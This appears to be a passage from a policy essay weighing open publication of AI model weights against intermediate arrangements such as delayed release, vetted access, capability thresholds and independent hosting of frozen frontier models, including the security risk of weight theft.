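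Biological threats are harder to defend against than software attacks, because nobody can send people an update that protects them from a new disease. DNA screening and better ventilation would help, but they take years to put in place. Resilience also offers little protection if the danger is an AI that speeds up AI research, because the harm would come from a later model whose abilities nobody knows yet. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that for some highly capable models the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits.

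Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. If they are right, resilience should be enough to handle most dangers, and a publication ban would do more harm than good. If capabilities advance much faster than institutions can adapt, a pause that binds open developers could provide that time. It would help only if governments used the time to repair software and improve screening, and a pause alone would not ensure that they did.

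### Access short of full publication

*Beyond the Binary*, a proposal from February 2026, would decide how open each model should be by assessing its risks and requiring evidence of its safety. There are several options between publishing the weights and keeping a model secret, and they leave the developer with different amounts of power:

| Arrangement | What the developer keeps | Can anyone withdraw access later? |
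|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Sole control until the release date | Only before that date |
| Access for vetted users on the developer's servers | The model, and usually the choice of users | Yes |
| Publication below a capability level | Sole control of its best models | Not for models already published |
| Public access to frozen frontier models through independent hosts | Ownership and some income, but no right to refuse users | Yes, if the hosts keep the weights secure |

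The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a form of delayed publication. AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return for the exemption, they would have to publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

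If companies had to publish each model's weights one year after launch, the public would normally be a year behind the frontier. But during a pause of more than a year, companies would have to publish even their most advanced models, and the public would catch up. This would spread the power to use AI, although a schedule set years earlier would trigger an irreversible release. Requiring a safety test before each release would avoid this problem, but it would give more power to whoever runs the test.

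Vetting allows a developer to give trusted people access to a dangerous model without publishing it. Security researchers could use it to look for software flaws, for example, and hospitals could use it for medical research. But if the developer chooses the users, it can exclude competitors and critics. A public body with published criteria and a right of appeal would be fairer, provided it could order the developer to admit people. Users would still have no copy of their own, so they could lose access if the developer or the government changed its mind.

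Allowing developers to publish models below a set capability level leaves users free to run those weaker models as they like. DeepSeek's first level, for example, depends on the best open model available, so whenever a less careful competitor publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek can publish more capable models without special approval. An absolute limit, such as a ban on publishing models that give real help with biological weapons, would not rise when competitors publish stronger models. But somebody would have to measure that help reliably, including the help users could get by modifying the model.

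Public access to frozen frontier models works best during a pause, because the models do not go out of date. Each developer could give its weights to a few independent hosts, such as national laboratories or groups of universities, which would have to serve anyone who met public rules. The developer would receive a fee but could no longer refuse customers. The hosts could still monitor for misuse and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

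The hosts would need tens of thousands of chips to serve a whole country. They would also have to guard the weights as securely as the developers do, since a stolen file is no easier to recall than a published one. If each host had an independent 2% chance of losing the file to thieves in a given year, five hosts would have about a 10% chance of at least one theft. Adding hosts would make it harder for any one of them to exclude a user, but would also make a theft more likely.
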